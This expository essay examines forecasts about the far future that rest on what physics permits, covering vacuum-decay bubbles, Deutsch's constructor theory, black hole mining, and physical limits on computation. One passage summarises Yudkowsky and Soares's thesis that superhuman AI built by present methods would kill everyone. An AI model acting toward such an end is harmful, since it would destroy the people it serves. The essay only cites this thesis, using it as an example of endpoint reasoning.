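# Forecasting the far future from what physics allows and what agents want

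## The argument and why the distant future might be predictable

Some forecasters of the very long run start from what the laws of physics allow and what capable agents would want. If an outcome is both possible and wanted, they conclude that it will probably happen, given enough time. We can call this inference the *physics-permits-it argument*. Cosmologists use it to discuss the fate of the universe, and philosophers use it to discuss where technology is heading. Anders Sandberg's book project *Grand Futures* is about what physics allows. Rob Wiblin, of the podcast *80,000 Hours*, describes it as a study of what living things might one day accomplish, given the laws of physics.

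### Brown's example

In *Adam Brown* (2024), Dwarkesh Patel asked Brown, a physicist at Stanford and Google DeepMind, about the ultimate fate of the universe. Brown's answer depended on the cosmological constant, an energy density of empty space that makes the expansion of the universe accelerate. It is the simplest explanation of dark energy, which *Ad Astra White Paper* (2026) puts at 68% of everything the universe now contains. If it really is constant, distant galaxies recede so fast that probes travelling at almost the speed of light would never reach those more than about a dozen billion light years away. Our descendants would then have a finite supply of free energy, which is energy that can do useful work. Once they had used it up, they would face heat death, a state in which no more useful work can be done. But Brown said that the constant can take other values in many natural extensions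 of known physics, and that our descendants "will be strongly incentivized" to lower it.

They would do so by moving space into a different vacuum. Picture a landscape in which height stands for energy density and each position stands for a setting of the underlying fields. A vacuum is the bottom of a valley, and the valley determines what particles and forces look like to anyone who lives there. Ours may be only a local low point, with deeper valleys beyond a ridge. Brown compared the situation to vapour in a cloud, which can condense by chance or because somebody seeds it. To seed space, an engineer would make a small bubble of the new vacuum. In the simplest treatment a bubble of radius R has energy 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε, where σ is the energy per unit area of its wall and ε is the drop in energy density from the old vacuum to the new. The wall term dominates when R is small. As *False-vacuum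 decay and flaws in Frampton's model of the origin of life* (2025) explains, a bubble below a critical radius shrinks away, while a larger one grows and converts the space around it. (Setting the derivative to zero gives that radius as 2σ/ε.)

Creating a bubble is dangerous because most of the vacua in these theories, Brown said, seem hostile to any form of intelligence. A bubble that changed the strength of electromagnetism along with the cosmological constant would be ruinous, and one that made the constant negative would eventually collapse. Nobody could undo the experiment. According to *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future*, the destruction would spread at nearly the speed of light and arrive without warning. The physicists Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia called vacuum decay "the ultimate ecological catastrophe" in a passage reprinted in *Heretics of the False Vacuum*.

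### The general form

Without the cosmology, the reasoning has this shape:

1. X is physically possible.
2. Some lasting, capable agent wants X.
3. Nothing stops that agent.
4. Enough time passes.

So X probably happens.

Each premise needs more support than it first seems to, as Brown's case shows. One premise is that X is possible. *Fate of the true-vacuum bubbles* (2017) cites measurements of the Higgs boson and top quark masses which suggest that our vacuum is probably metastable, meaning that it is long-lived but could decay to a lower-energy state. However, *False vacuum decay* (2022) notes that undiscovered physics, at energies far beyond any collider, might stabilise it. The lower-energy state that the Higgs and top quark measurements point to also has different particles and different laws, whereas Brown's descendants want a vacuum almost exactly like ours with slightly lower energy.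 Brown relies on some of the leading theories of quantum gravity to argue that such a vacuum exists, and he said plainly that this part is speculative.

Descendants have a reason to tamper with the cosmological constant only if it would otherwise stay the same, and astronomers are no longer sure that it would. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps the distribution of galaxies, has produced hints that dark energy changes over time. According to *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026), DESI's data combined with the cosmic microwave background favoured change at 2.6 standard deviations in the first data release and 3.1 in the second. *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026) reports a preference of up to 4.2 when supernovae are added, still short of the five that physicists usually require before announcing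 a discovery. *Evolving Dark Energy Is Vacuum Energy After All* (2026) cautions that Bayesian comparisons, which penalise a model for its extra adjustable parameters, often give a different picture. If dark energy fades away by itself, free energy might be unlimited without anyone's help, and descendants would then have no reason to attempt a very dangerous experiment.

"Nothing stops that agent" is the most ambiguous of the four. It could rule out every obstacle, including the difficulty of the task, in which case the conclusion follows almost by definition. It could also mean only that no catastrophe or rival intervenes, and then the task might still be too hard. Brown made one proviso of this second kind, that "we do not blow ourselves up in some other way". The same physics that gives some agents a reason to make a bubble also gives others a reason to stop them, because the bubble would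 engulf everyone in its path. Brown said that a civilisation able to make one would therefore need a government that prevents individuals from trying.

As for time, Brown described a version of the argument that needs no agents. If vacuum decay is possible, a quantum fluctuation will eventually cause it. This reasoning is sound because the chance of decay per unit of time stays roughly fixed. If that chance is p in each period, the probability of at least one decay in n periods is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as n grows. The reasoning doesn't carry over to agents, who can die out or change their minds, and whose free energy in this case runs down while they wait.

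### Could, will be able to, will

People who discuss the far future often confuse three forecasts: that someone *could* do X, that someone *will be able to* do X, and that someone *will* do X. A forecaster can support the first with physics alone. The second also requires an argument that research will go on long enough and succeed, which is roughly the content of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. The third also depends on what people choose to do with the capability. Bostrom points out in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that gaining a capability does not imply using it in any particular way, or at all. For example, a water company is able to poison its customers, but we don't expect it to.

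Brown moved between these forecasts in one conversation. When Patel asked whether changing the vacuum would be routine for descendants who were colonising the stars, he replied that it was not inconsistent with the known laws of physics, "which means that it's just engineering". This is a claim about what someone could do, and it uses a physicist's rule of thumb that anything the laws of physics allow is at worst difficult. Earlier he had said that our descendants would basically be forced to try, which is a claim about what they will do. His most careful claim was that, if physics is as we believe and we survive, our distant descendants "will eventually have to confront" this issue. That is weaker than either of the other claims, because a civilisation can confront the issue and decide to leave the universe alone.

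The word "could" also has two meanings. Something is *physically possible* if it is consistent with the laws of nature, whether or not anyone could ever bring it about. It is *practically feasible* if actual agents can achieve it with the knowledge, materials, money, time and cooperation they can get. For example, it is physically possible for a thorough shuffle to put a pack of cards in perfect order, suit by suit, but there are about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, so nobody will ever see a fair shuffle do it. Yet a child can sort the same pack by hand in five minutes. The final state is identical in both cases, so we can't infer from its possibility alone how hard it is to reach, which depends on the method and on who is trying. A flight across the Atlantic was as physically possible in 1800 as it is now, but nobody alive then could have made one.

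If Brown is right about the theories, his bubble is possible in the way that the lucky shuffle is, but we don't know whether anyone will ever find the equivalent of sorting the cards by hand. The hard part is control, because engineers would have to squeeze enough energy into a tiny region of exactly the right shape, without making a black hole, and hit one particular valley in the landscape. Brown did not expect the amount of energy to be the obstacle. The bubble would need far more than present particle colliders can concentrate, but much less than the energy in the mass of a 70-kilogram person, about 6 × 10¹⁸ joules.

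### Desire and fate

The two questions predate the cosmology. The physicist J. D. Bernal began his forecast in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929) by separating "the future of desire and the future of fate". Fate was what will inevitably happen, and it concerned the whole universe of space and time rather than human wishes. He thought we know the astronomical, geological and biological parts of it well enough, compared with human behaviour, to treat them as a fixed background. He called the forecaster's own desires "the most delusive guides", because people fill the unknown future with whatever the present lacks. But he thought the desires of the people who will live through that future were already becoming the chief agent of change in the universe.

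Bernal then cautioned that people rarely bring about the change they wanted, which bears directly on the second premise. If he is right, a forecaster who knows what agents want can predict that something will change, but is much less able to predict what it will change into.

He also thought the outcome grows more uncertain the further ahead one looks, because developments in different fields affect one another at rates nobody can predict. Brown made a similar point to Patel, saying that the "long lever arm" of questions about the distant future turns small uncertainties into enormous ones.

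### Why an endpoint may be easier to predict than the path

Bostrom denies that the future must become less predictable the further ahead we look. It may be very hard to say where a traveller will be one hour into her journey, yet quite predictable that she will have reached her destination after five. A closed road or a missed turning affects where she is after the first hour, but she is steering towards her destination and can make up for it by the fifth. If she were drifting on a raft, such disturbances would add up. Bostrom suggests that the very long-term future of humanity may likewise be relatively easy to predict, as a subject for the natural sciences, particularly cosmology. He counts ruling out even a single scenario as some degree of prediction.

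Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on the same idea in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They divide predictions into "hard calls" and "easy calls". In his review of the book, Steven Adler explains that easy calls concern endpoints, the states a system settles into whatever route it takes, while hard calls concern dates and particular steps. Lincoln Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes the book's example of an ice cube in hot water. Nobody can calculate where each molecule will go, but "we know where almost all paths lead". One of the easy calls Quirk found in the book is nearly word for word the argument from what physics permits, that if something looks possible under the laws of physics, one can predict that someone will eventually do it. Yudkowsky and Soares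 apply this to technology in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, part of the book's online supplement. They write that it is difficult to predict which devices a superintelligence would invent, but easier to predict that its technology would run close to the physical limits.

The ice cube and the traveller are predictable for different reasons, which affects how much confidence each can lend to a forecast. Ice melts in hot water, whether or not anyone wants it to, because the melted arrangements of molecules vastly outnumber the frozen ones for the energy available. The traveller arrives because she wants to and can correct her mistakes. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, also from the supplement, gives a similar example: a person playing the chess program Stockfish cannot foresee its moves but can easily foresee that it will win. Almost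 all forecasts about what descendants will do are of this second kind, so they need a known goal. The rules of chess define Stockfish's goal, but the forecaster has to supply one for a civilisation billions of years away.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use the example of a lottery ticket, which weakens the case for the bolder forecasts. Someone who has no idea which numbers will be drawn can still confidently predict that any given ticket will lose. A detailed forecast of the far future is likewise very likely to be wrong, unless something makes many different histories lead to the same outcome. Quirk, who finds much of the book persuasive, objects that the comparison with physics implies a confidence close to that of natural law. The objection seems fair, since even Yudkowsky and Soares's list of easy predictions includes one that would have failed. In 1972 anyone would have predicted that Vesna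 Vulović would die when her plane crashed, but she survived.

### When the path decides

Endpoint reasoning fails when there are several possible endpoints and the route determines which one is reached. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. But if it starts on a ridge between two bowls, a breath of air decides which one it falls into, and it stays there however long we wait. Bostrom allows that technological history may contain similar "bifurcation points", where it could take either of two paths and produce quite different technological systems.

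Bernal's 1929 forecast has this form. He expected people to colonise space and replace much of the human body with machinery, and he gave that scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance". He saw at least three possible outcomes. Humanity might stabilise and live an oscillating existence for millennia, advance as a whole, or split, with a scientific minority leaving the rest behind. All three are physically possible, and each would suit some people. He thought the outcome would depend on whether people's desires changed once they could see the consequences of their own actions, and he left that question open.

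The vacuum case is worse, because the first bubble to form in a region of space determines the outcome for everyone nearby. A careful civilisation, a careless experimenter or a random quantum fluctuation could start that bubble, and each might leave the region in a different vacuum state. No later agent could reverse the change, since the bubble wall would already have passed through. So even a forecaster who knew for certain that our vacuum is unstable could conclude only that space eventually ends up in some other state, and could say almost nothing about whether anyone is alive in it.

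## Forbidden by physics or only hard to build

The first premise of the physics-permits-it argument is that X is possible. People usually support it with the rule of thumb that Brown used with Patel, that a proposal either breaks a law of nature or is "just engineering". We can call this rule the *forbidden-or-engineering test*.

Brown's version concerns the laws that physicists already know. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, defends a stronger version that covers all laws of nature, including undiscovered ones. He claims in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that anything these laws don't forbid is "achievable, given the right knowledge". The newsletter in/congruent reprints the passage in *Travelling at the speed of light* (2023).

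Deutsch reaches this conclusion by sorting every conceivable physical change into three kinds. Some changes, such as sending a message faster than light, never happen because a law of physics forbids them. Some happen by themselves, as when hydrogen collapses into stars. The rest happen only where the knowledge to cause them already exists, for instance in genes or brains. Air and water turn into a tree only if a tree's DNA directs the work, and raw materials turn into a radio telescope only if somebody knows how to build one. Deutsch says these are the only possibilities, so any change the laws allow could be brought about with enough knowledge.

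### Deutsch's argument

He argues by supposing the opposite:

1. Suppose that technology could never achieve some transformation, whatever anybody knew.
2. That fact would be a regularity in nature, and a testable one, because people could try to break it.
3. Every regularity in nature has an explanation.
4. The explanation would be a law of nature, or a consequence of one.
5. So a law forbids the transformation after all.

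It follows that if no law forbids a transformation, some possible knowledge would be enough to achieve it.

Deutsch's *Constructor Theory* (2012) turned this into a proposal for rewriting physics. A *constructor* is anything that can cause a change and keep its ability to cause it again, such as a catalyst, a heat engine or (roughly) a factory. A *task* is a specified change from certain starting states to final ones. A task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or how well the performer could keep its ability to do so. Otherwise the task is impossible, and *Constructor theory of time* (2025) states explicitly that there is no third option.

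One advantage of thinking this way is that a single prohibition explains many failures. Deutsch imagines an inventor whose perpetual motion machine doesn't work. A critic could truthfully tell him that the axle exerts too little torque on the wheel, but then he may go home and build a better axle. If the critic tells him, also truthfully, that the machine would violate the conservation of energy, he can stop trying.

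The argument is valid, so any fault must lie in its premises. Someone who thinks that nature contains brute facts, which have no explanation, will reject the third step. But the phrase "or a consequence of one" in the fourth causes more trouble in practice. The laws of physics have endless consequences, and physicists have worked out only a few of them. A transformation may be impossible because of the way gravity, heat and the strength of materials combine, even if no textbook mentions it. To be sure that a proposal passes Deutsch's test, we would need the complete laws and everything that follows from them. Brown's test is much easier to apply, since we only have to compare the proposal with known physics and notice no conflict, but an impossible proposal is also much more likely to pass it.

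The phrase "given the right knowledge" also needs care, because the fact that some piece of knowledge would solve a problem doesn't mean that anyone can get it. A safe with a forty-digit combination opens at once for anyone who has the number, but a thief without it, trying a trillion combinations a second, would need about 3 × 10²⁰ years to try them all.

### What "achievable" covers

Deutsch answers the thief that limits of time and resources belong in the description of the task. The book applies his dichotomy to each transformation "to be performed in a given time with given resources". Opening the safe is possible, even though opening it this century, starting with no information about the combination, may well be impossible.

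His own example in *Constructor Theory* is the task of turning a mass m of hydrogen into a mass M of gold, using no more than an energy E. Relativity makes this impossible if E is less than (M − m)c², and any real device would presumably need much more. For a fixed amount of gold, a line on a graph of m against E would separate the possible tasks from the impossible ones and show the minimum energy needed for each mass of hydrogen. The dichotomy between possible and impossible can therefore express any limit on time or resources, provided that the task's description includes the limit. A forecaster who says only that making gold is possible leaves out the important part, which is how much hydrogen and energy it would take.

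Two other features of these tasks make them awkward to use in forecasting. First, performing a task doesn't include building the constructor or gathering its materials. Deutsch calls a task that does include these steps "pharaonic", after the pharaoh who made his slaves find their own materials for bricks, and he accepts that whether such a task is possible depends partly on what is available nearby. Second, a task can't refer to a particular object. Turning the Eiffel Tower into a billion toy models of itself is not a task in his sense, though turning a structure with the tower's specification into toys is. But forecasts of the far future are mostly about particular things, such as our descendants, these galaxies and the remaining free energy.

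Classifying tasks as possible or impossible also doesn't predict what will happen. Deutsch writes that possible tasks may never be performed, and *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) describes the theory as concerned with what is possible or impossible, regardless of whether it occurs. An impossible task might even happen once, because "impossible" means that nothing can do it repeatedly, in a cycle, with arbitrary accuracy, as *Laws of Nature as Constraints* (2021) explains. The second law of thermodynamics, for example, forbids an engine that repeatedly turns heat entirely into work, but it doesn't rule out a single chance fluctuation that does so. *Constructor Theory of Information* (2014) also excludes probability from the fundamental laws, so such laws could not yield a statement like "X will probably happen."

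Deutsch argues that which transformations happen depends on which knowledge people create and what they choose to do with it. He says that an explanation of how almost any transformation could happen must include why people would keep the plan for it and reject rival plans, so moral knowledge matters as well as technical knowledge. He also doubts that anyone could program our civilisation to carry out arbitrary tasks indefinitely, "because we may not want to".

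The science journalist John Horgan thinks that Deutsch promises far too much. In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, he answers yes and argues that science is already running into cognitive, physical and economic limits. He cites the astrophysicist Martin Rees on the cognitive limits, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?* quotes a later warning from Rees that science "will hit the buffers at some point". In *The Infinite Optimism of David Deutsch*, Horgan (2025) gives an economic reason for the stall in fundamental physics, which he blames on the reluctance of taxpayers and politicians to pay for gigantic accelerators.

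Deutsch replies to Rees that believing in truths we could never understand is like believing in magic. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* argues that anything beyond our understanding would still affect things within it, so if some knowledge were out of reach, all of it would be. This seems too strong, since astronomers predicted eclipses very well before anyone had heard of relativity. Deutsch also compares people to universal computers, each of which can run any program another can, given enough memory and time. He thinks people are universal in a similar way, so we can explain whatever anyone else can. This argument is more persuasive, but it again depends on having enough resources, in this case memory and time.

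The accelerators don't refute Deutsch either, because he calls a shortage of knowledge or wealth a "parochial" obstacle, meaning one that no law of physics requires. They still matter to a forecaster, because a parochial obstacle that lasts forever limits the future as much as a law would. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, an interview with Horgan, Deutsch distinguishes his optimism from his expectation that progress will continue. By optimism he means the view that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge, and that reason and science can supply it. Horgan's economic evidence counts against the expectation but has little bearing on the optimism.

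### What could an arbitrarily advanced civilisation do?

Physicists often use the forbidden-or-engineering test in research to find out what the laws of physics forbid, with no interest in forecasting. In *Wormholes, Time Machines, and the Weak Energy Condition* (1988), Michael Morris, Kip Thorne and Ulvi Yurtsever asked what constraints those laws place on an "arbitrarily advanced civilization". If such a civilisation could solve every engineering problem, anything it still couldn't do would be forbidden by physical law.

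"Wormholes, Time Machines, and the Weak Energy Condition" argues that a civilisation able to make a wormhole, a tunnel through space that joins two distant places, and hold it open could also turn it into a time machine. It would keep one mouth at home and send the other on a round trip at close to the speed of light. Because moving clocks run slow, the travelling mouth might come back one year older while the mouth at home has aged ten. Seen through the tunnel, however, the clocks at the two mouths still agree. So someone who steps into the travelling mouth on its return comes out of the home mouth nine years earlier, when that mouth had also aged only one year.

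Light rays that converge as they enter the tunnel must spread out again as they leave, but the gravity of ordinary matter only pulls rays together. Holding the tunnel open therefore requires "exotic" matter at its narrowest part, with a tension greater than its energy density, so that some observers would measure its energy as negative. Physicists have several rules, called energy conditions, that would exclude such matter. Morris, Thorne and Yurtsever left open whether the relevant one holds in quantum theory.

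Stephen Hawking answered in 1992 with his *chronology protection conjecture*, which states that the laws of physics prevent time machines from forming. He reasoned that just as the wormhole was about to become a time machine, quantum fluctuations in empty space could pass through it and arrive back where and when they had started. They would add to themselves repeatedly until their energy wrecked the machine. He couldn't prove this, because a full calculation needs a theory of quantum gravity. The imaginary civilisation was still useful, because asking what it would need to build a wormhole, and what it could then do with one, led physicists to two possible prohibitions. General relativity on its own has solutions that contain wormholes, so a hasty user of the test would have classed them as only hard to build.

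### Mining a black hole

Brown has worked through a case of his own, which shows better than any other how the test can mislead. Suppose that our distant descendants have burned all the stars and want the energy in black holes. Hawking showed in the 1970s that black holes slowly give it back as a faint glow, now called Hawking radiation. Brown (2012), in *Tensile Strength and the Mining of Black Holes*, gives the time for a hole of mass M to evaporate completely as

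t = 5120π b G²M³ / ħc⁴,

where G is Newton's constant, ħ is the reduced Planck constant, c is the speed of light and b is a number that depends on which light particles exist. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, this is 10⁵⁷ times the age of the universe.

The M³ follows from a rough estimate in Planck units, in which G, ħ and c all equal one. Each photon carries an energy of about 1/M, so the hole must emit about M² of them to lose its mass. It emits roughly one in the time light takes to cross it, which is about M, so it evaporates in a time of about M³.

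But there are many more photons near the horizon, the surface from which nothing can return. Almost all of them fall back in, because a photon that close escapes only if it is heading almost straight up. In 1983 William Unruh and Robert Wald proposed lowering a box on a rope, filling it with this trapped radiation and hauling it out. Let χ be the rate of a clock at the box's depth relative to one far away, so that χ falls from 1 far away to 0 at the horizon. About 1/χ² photons are then available per crossing time. A box that reached a depth where χ is about 1/M could collect M² photons per crossing time, and would empty the hole in a time proportional to M. For a solar mass, that is about five microseconds, ignoring numerical factors.

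The problem is the rope, whose tension T can't exceed its mass per unit length μ multiplied by c². Vibrations travel along a rope at a speed of √(T/μ), so a rope under more tension than this would carry signals faster than light. Brown derives the same limit from the averaged null energy condition, the most permissive of the energy conditions, which all observed matter obeys. The limit allows a rope weighing one kilogram per metre to bear 9 × 10¹⁶ newtons. Even flawless carbon nanotubes of the same weight per metre could bear no more than a hundred-millionth of that.

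Near a black hole, the limit on a rope's strength is too low. A uniform rope that hangs down to the horizon needs a tension of exactly μc² to hold itself up, where μ is its mass per unit length. That is the most tension nature allows, so even the strongest rope has no strength left to carry a box. Cutting off the bottom of the rope frees only enough strength to carry a box as heavy as the piece removed. A weaker rope could in principle taper toward the bottom, like the cable of a space elevator. But if the top is thin enough not to collapse into a black hole itself, the bottom is too thin to survive the heat at the depths where mining would be worthwhile.

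Even with ropes of the maximum strength, three effects limit the mining:

- **Melting.** The radiation gets hotter towards the horizon, and a rope survives at depth χ only if μ is greater than about 1/(χM)².
- **Collapse.** If the ropes together weigh more than half a Planck mass per Planck length, they form a black hole.
- **Width.** No box on a single rope can be much wider than one wavelength of the radiation, so each rope can lift only about one photon per crossing time.

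The width limit means that collecting more photons requires more ropes, and the collapse limit allows only about 1/μ ropes. Miners can therefore collect at most about 1/μ photons per crossing time, so emptying the hole takes at least μM³. Lighter ropes reduce this minimum time, but ropes that are too light melt. Melting limits collection to about μM² photons per crossing time. The best compromise is μ = 1/M, where the two limits are equal and emptying the hole takes at least M². Both bounds on the time leave out numerical factors. For a given kind of rope, μM³ is the stricter bound for the largest holes.

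For the Sun's mass, M² comes to about 10²⁵ years, or 10¹⁵ times the present age of the universe. This is far shorter than 10⁵⁷ times the age of the universe, but still very long. Even to achieve that, the miners would need ropes that weigh about fifteen billionths of a gram per metre and can each hold up more than a hundred tonnes on Earth.

Brown checked the other ways of holding a box near a black hole, and they all fail at one and a half times the radius of the horizon. A box can't stay in a free orbit any closer in, a rocket quickly runs out of fuel and its exhaust adds to the hole's mass, and a rigid shell around the hole becomes unstable. He also found that the boxes are unnecessary, because strings dangled through the horizon draw off radiation by themselves at the same rate as boxes on ropes could.

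For the nearly thirty years that Unruh and Wald's proposal stood, anybody who applied the forbidden-or-engineering test to rapid black hole mining would have found no law against it and concluded that it was just an engineering problem. The energy conditions were already known, but nobody had applied them to the rope, which is the sort of equipment people take for granted in a thought experiment. The connection wasn't obvious to Brown either. He told Patel that he began because fast mining offended his intuition, and that when he thought harder, his original reasons didn't make sense. He still has no deep explanation of why black holes can't be mined quickly.

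A rope with tension above μc² would be made of the same exotic matter that holds a wormhole open. If quantum gravity turns out to allow large amounts of such matter, Brown's prohibition fails too.

### Not forbidden so far

The mining case involved a consequence that people had overlooked. A proposal can also pass the test because nobody has discovered the relevant law. In 1880, a physicist would have called a ship that travels at twice the speed of light an engineering problem, because Newton's mechanics sets no limit on speed. Einstein introduced the limit in 1905. "Not forbidden by known physics" is therefore a weaker claim than "permitted", and it is weakest where known physics is least complete. Brown's bubble of new vacuum depends on quantum gravity, one of the least complete areas of physics.

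Physics ordinarily predicts what will happen from starting conditions and laws of motion. Deutsch argues that this approach can show that a task is impossible, but can't show that one is possible until somebody has designed a constructor for it. Physicists have argued for years about whether controlled fusion, molecular assemblers, an end to ageing and (at one time) aeroplanes were possible, and he thinks those arguments rested more on intuition than on science. He hopes that constructor theory will supply principles stating that certain tasks are possible, which would rule out obstacles even from undiscovered laws. One candidate is that any properly connected network of possible tasks is itself possible. These principles are conjectures, and he concedes that this one may be only an approximation.

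Known physics can also be wrong in the other direction, by forbidding something that is possible. Patel asked Brown how surprised he would be if people could communicate faster than light in a million years. Brown found the question very hard and pointed out that physicists have believed in the limit for only about a century, but he gave a 98% chance that it will still hold for the next hundred years. Wolfram (2009), in *What Is Ultimately Possible in Physics?*, thinks that much about what is possible will remain unknown until we have the ultimate theory of physics, and that even having the theory may not be enough.

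### Permitted but far too slow

Some tasks break no physical law and have a known method, but the method takes too long to be useful. A child can easily sort a shuffled pack of cards because there is a much faster method than shuffling at random until the cards fall in order. For some problems, there may be no method much better than random guessing.

In *Quantum Computation vs. Firewalls* (2013), Daniel Harlow and Patrick Hayden examined a thought experiment that other physicists had proposed. An observer collects the radiation from an old black hole, decodes it to extract one particular quantum bit, and then jumps in. Inside, she would apparently find a partner of that bit entangled with two things at once, more strongly than quantum theory allows. Harlow and Hayden argued that even on a quantum computer, the decoding time grows exponentially with the hole's entropy, whereas the evaporation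 time grows only as a modest power of it. A solar-mass black hole has an entropy of about 10⁷⁷ and lasts for about 10¹¹⁸ Planck times (the Planck time is the natural smallest unit of time in physics). The number of decoding steps would have more than 10⁷⁶ digits, so the hole would evaporate long before the observer finished decoding.

The result depends on a conjecture about what quantum computers can't do quickly, and on real black holes having no special structure that allows a shortcut. If the result is right, no law of physics forbids the decoding itself, but nobody will ever finish it in time.

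*NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, examines whether a different sort of machine could get round this kind of difficulty. NP-complete problems are a large family whose solutions are easy to check but, with all known methods, very slow to find in the worst cases. One old idea is to use soap film to solve the hard problem of linking towns by the shortest network of roads. If you dip two glass plates joined by pegs into soapy water, the film that forms between the pegs tends to minimise its length. Aaronson tried it, and the film sometimes settled into a network that wasn't the shortest. Another idea is to leave a computer running, fly away at close to the speed of light and come back when it has finished. Relativity allows this, but to skip an exponentially long calculation the ship needs an exponentially large amount of energy.

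Aaronson suggested that physicists might come to treat the hardness of these problems as a principle of nature, comparable to the second law of thermodynamics. This applies Deutsch's argument. If no device of any kind ever solves such problems quickly, whatever its builders know, that regularity calls for a law. In a later essay, Aaronson (2011) argued that how *efficiently* something can be computed matters to philosophy, as well as whether it can be computed at all.

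Deutsch is less impressed by existing computational complexity theory. It counts abstract steps, whereas builders care about mass and time. It also describes how the required resources grow as problems get larger, so it often can't be used to tell whether a particular problem is out of reach. This hardly matters for the black hole, where the two numbers are extremely far apart, but it matters a lot for a task like designing a complicated machine, because many individual cases of a hard problem turn out to be easy.

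### Questions that nobody can settle

Wolfram suggests that there may be no way to find out whether something can be built. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether the program will eventually stop. Such questions are called undecidable. Wolfram suspects that the universe works like a simple program, and that often the only way to learn what such a program does is to run it. He gives the example of large wormholes. A simple law might settle whether they are possible, but otherwise we might have to check arrangements of matter one by one to see whether any turns into a wormhole. Whether such an arrangement exists "could be formally undecidable, at least in an infinite universe".

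He presents this only as a possibility that depends on a condition, and he offers no proof for wormholes. But undecidability does arise in physics. Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved in 2015 that no general procedure can determine whether an infinite lattice of interacting quantum particles has an energy gap above its lowest state.

In Wolfram's example, a long enough search would eventually find an arrangement of matter that turns into a wormhole, if one exists. If none exists, the search would never end, and there may be no proof that it is hopeless, so people might never be able to rule out that someone will find a way.

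Wolfram's undecidability claim is about an infinite universe. He accepts that a finite calculation could answer any finite question, though we might be unable to run it. A civilisation with limited matter and energy in a limited region has only finitely many arrangements to try. If the cosmological constant really is constant, our descendants are in that position, and the length of the search is a bigger obstacle for them than undecidability.

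## How the limits of the possible are calculated

Physicists can already calculate bounds on what anyone could do with a limited supply of matter and energy. They derive an *upper bound* from a law of nature, and no technology can exceed it. A *lower bound* is what a particular design could achieve. Forecasts are safest when they assume capabilities below the lower bound.

Energy shows how the two fit together. Relativity gives any mass m an energy of

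E = mc²,

so a kilogram of anything holds 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, about what a 21-megaton bomb releases. No machine will ever get more than this out of a kilogram of fuel. Splitting the atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 0.09% of it. Fusing deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, releases about 0.4%. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, notes that matter spiralling into a black hole gives off 5.7% of its mass as light. Astronomers see black holes doing this, but nobody knows how to build a power station around one. So a forecast that people will get 10¹³ joules from a kilogram of fuel is safe, because reactors already can. A forecast of 10¹⁷ is wrong, and physics alone can't settle one of 10¹⁶.

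An upper bound fails if physicists have the law wrong or if somebody finds a way to avoid one of its assumptions, while a lower bound fails if the designer has overlooked something, as Unruh and Wald overlooked the strength of their rope.

### What a kilogram can compute

Computers erase information all the time. An AND gate, for example, turns two bits into one, and from the output alone nobody can always tell what the inputs were. The laws of motion never merge two different histories into one, so the lost information has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat that this can produce. Erasing one bit into surroundings at temperature T costs at least

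kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this *Landauer limit* is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule pays for erasing at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

The limit depends on the temperature of the surroundings. In deep space, at 2.7 kelvin, erasing a bit could take a hundredth of the energy it takes on Earth. The minimum will fall further as the universe cools, so some writers predict that advanced civilisations will sleep until then. The limit applies only to erasure, and in 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any calculation in reversible steps, which erase nothing. According to Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, John von Neumann had guessed in the 1950s that every logical operation must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy. Anyone who used that figure to set an upper bound on computing would have excluded machines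 that physics allows. In practice, even a reversible computer makes errors, and correcting them requires erasure.

Lloyd himself asked how fast a one-kilogram computer could run. A quantum system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a state that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the old one. If each logical operation requires one such change, a computer can perform at most

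2E/πħ

operations per second. Setting E to mc² gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ for one kilogram. Splitting the work among more processors doesn't help, because each of them gets less energy and runs more slowly.

This bound alone rules out some forecasts. Suppose that a kilogram of computer now performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and that the figure doubles every two years. It would reach Lloyd's bound in about 240 years, so the doubling has to stop by then, however chips are made.

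It is much harder to tell how close to the bound anyone could get. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd specifies that E counts only energy above the system's lowest possible state. Almost all the energy in an ordinary laptop is in the mass of its particles and does no computing. Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" would have to release all of it, which would turn the machine into a plasma at about 600 million kelvin. Even if it made fewer than one error in 10¹⁰ operations, clearing the errors would mean passing 4 × 10²⁶ watts through a one-litre box, slightly more than the Sun's output. If the atoms stay intact, Lloyd's estimate drops to about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, about one fifty-billionth of the bound. Yudkowsky and Soares forecast that a superintelligence's technology would run close to the physical limits, but the meaning of that forecast depends greatly on which of these limits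 they have in mind.

Existing quantum computers flip a bit as fast as the bound allows for the energy they devote to flipping it, though that energy is tiny. But the bound applies to changes of state, and it may not limit logical operations in the same way. In 2017 the physicist Stephen Jordan described quantum computers whose speed, for a given average energy, can grow without limit as the calculation gets longer. He concluded that energy alone doesn't cap the speed of computing. The cap also requires assumptions about how densely information can be packed and how fast it can travel.

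Black holes provide a limit on the packing. The entropy of a black hole is proportional to the area A of its horizon, and in bits it comes to

A / (4ℓ² ln 2),

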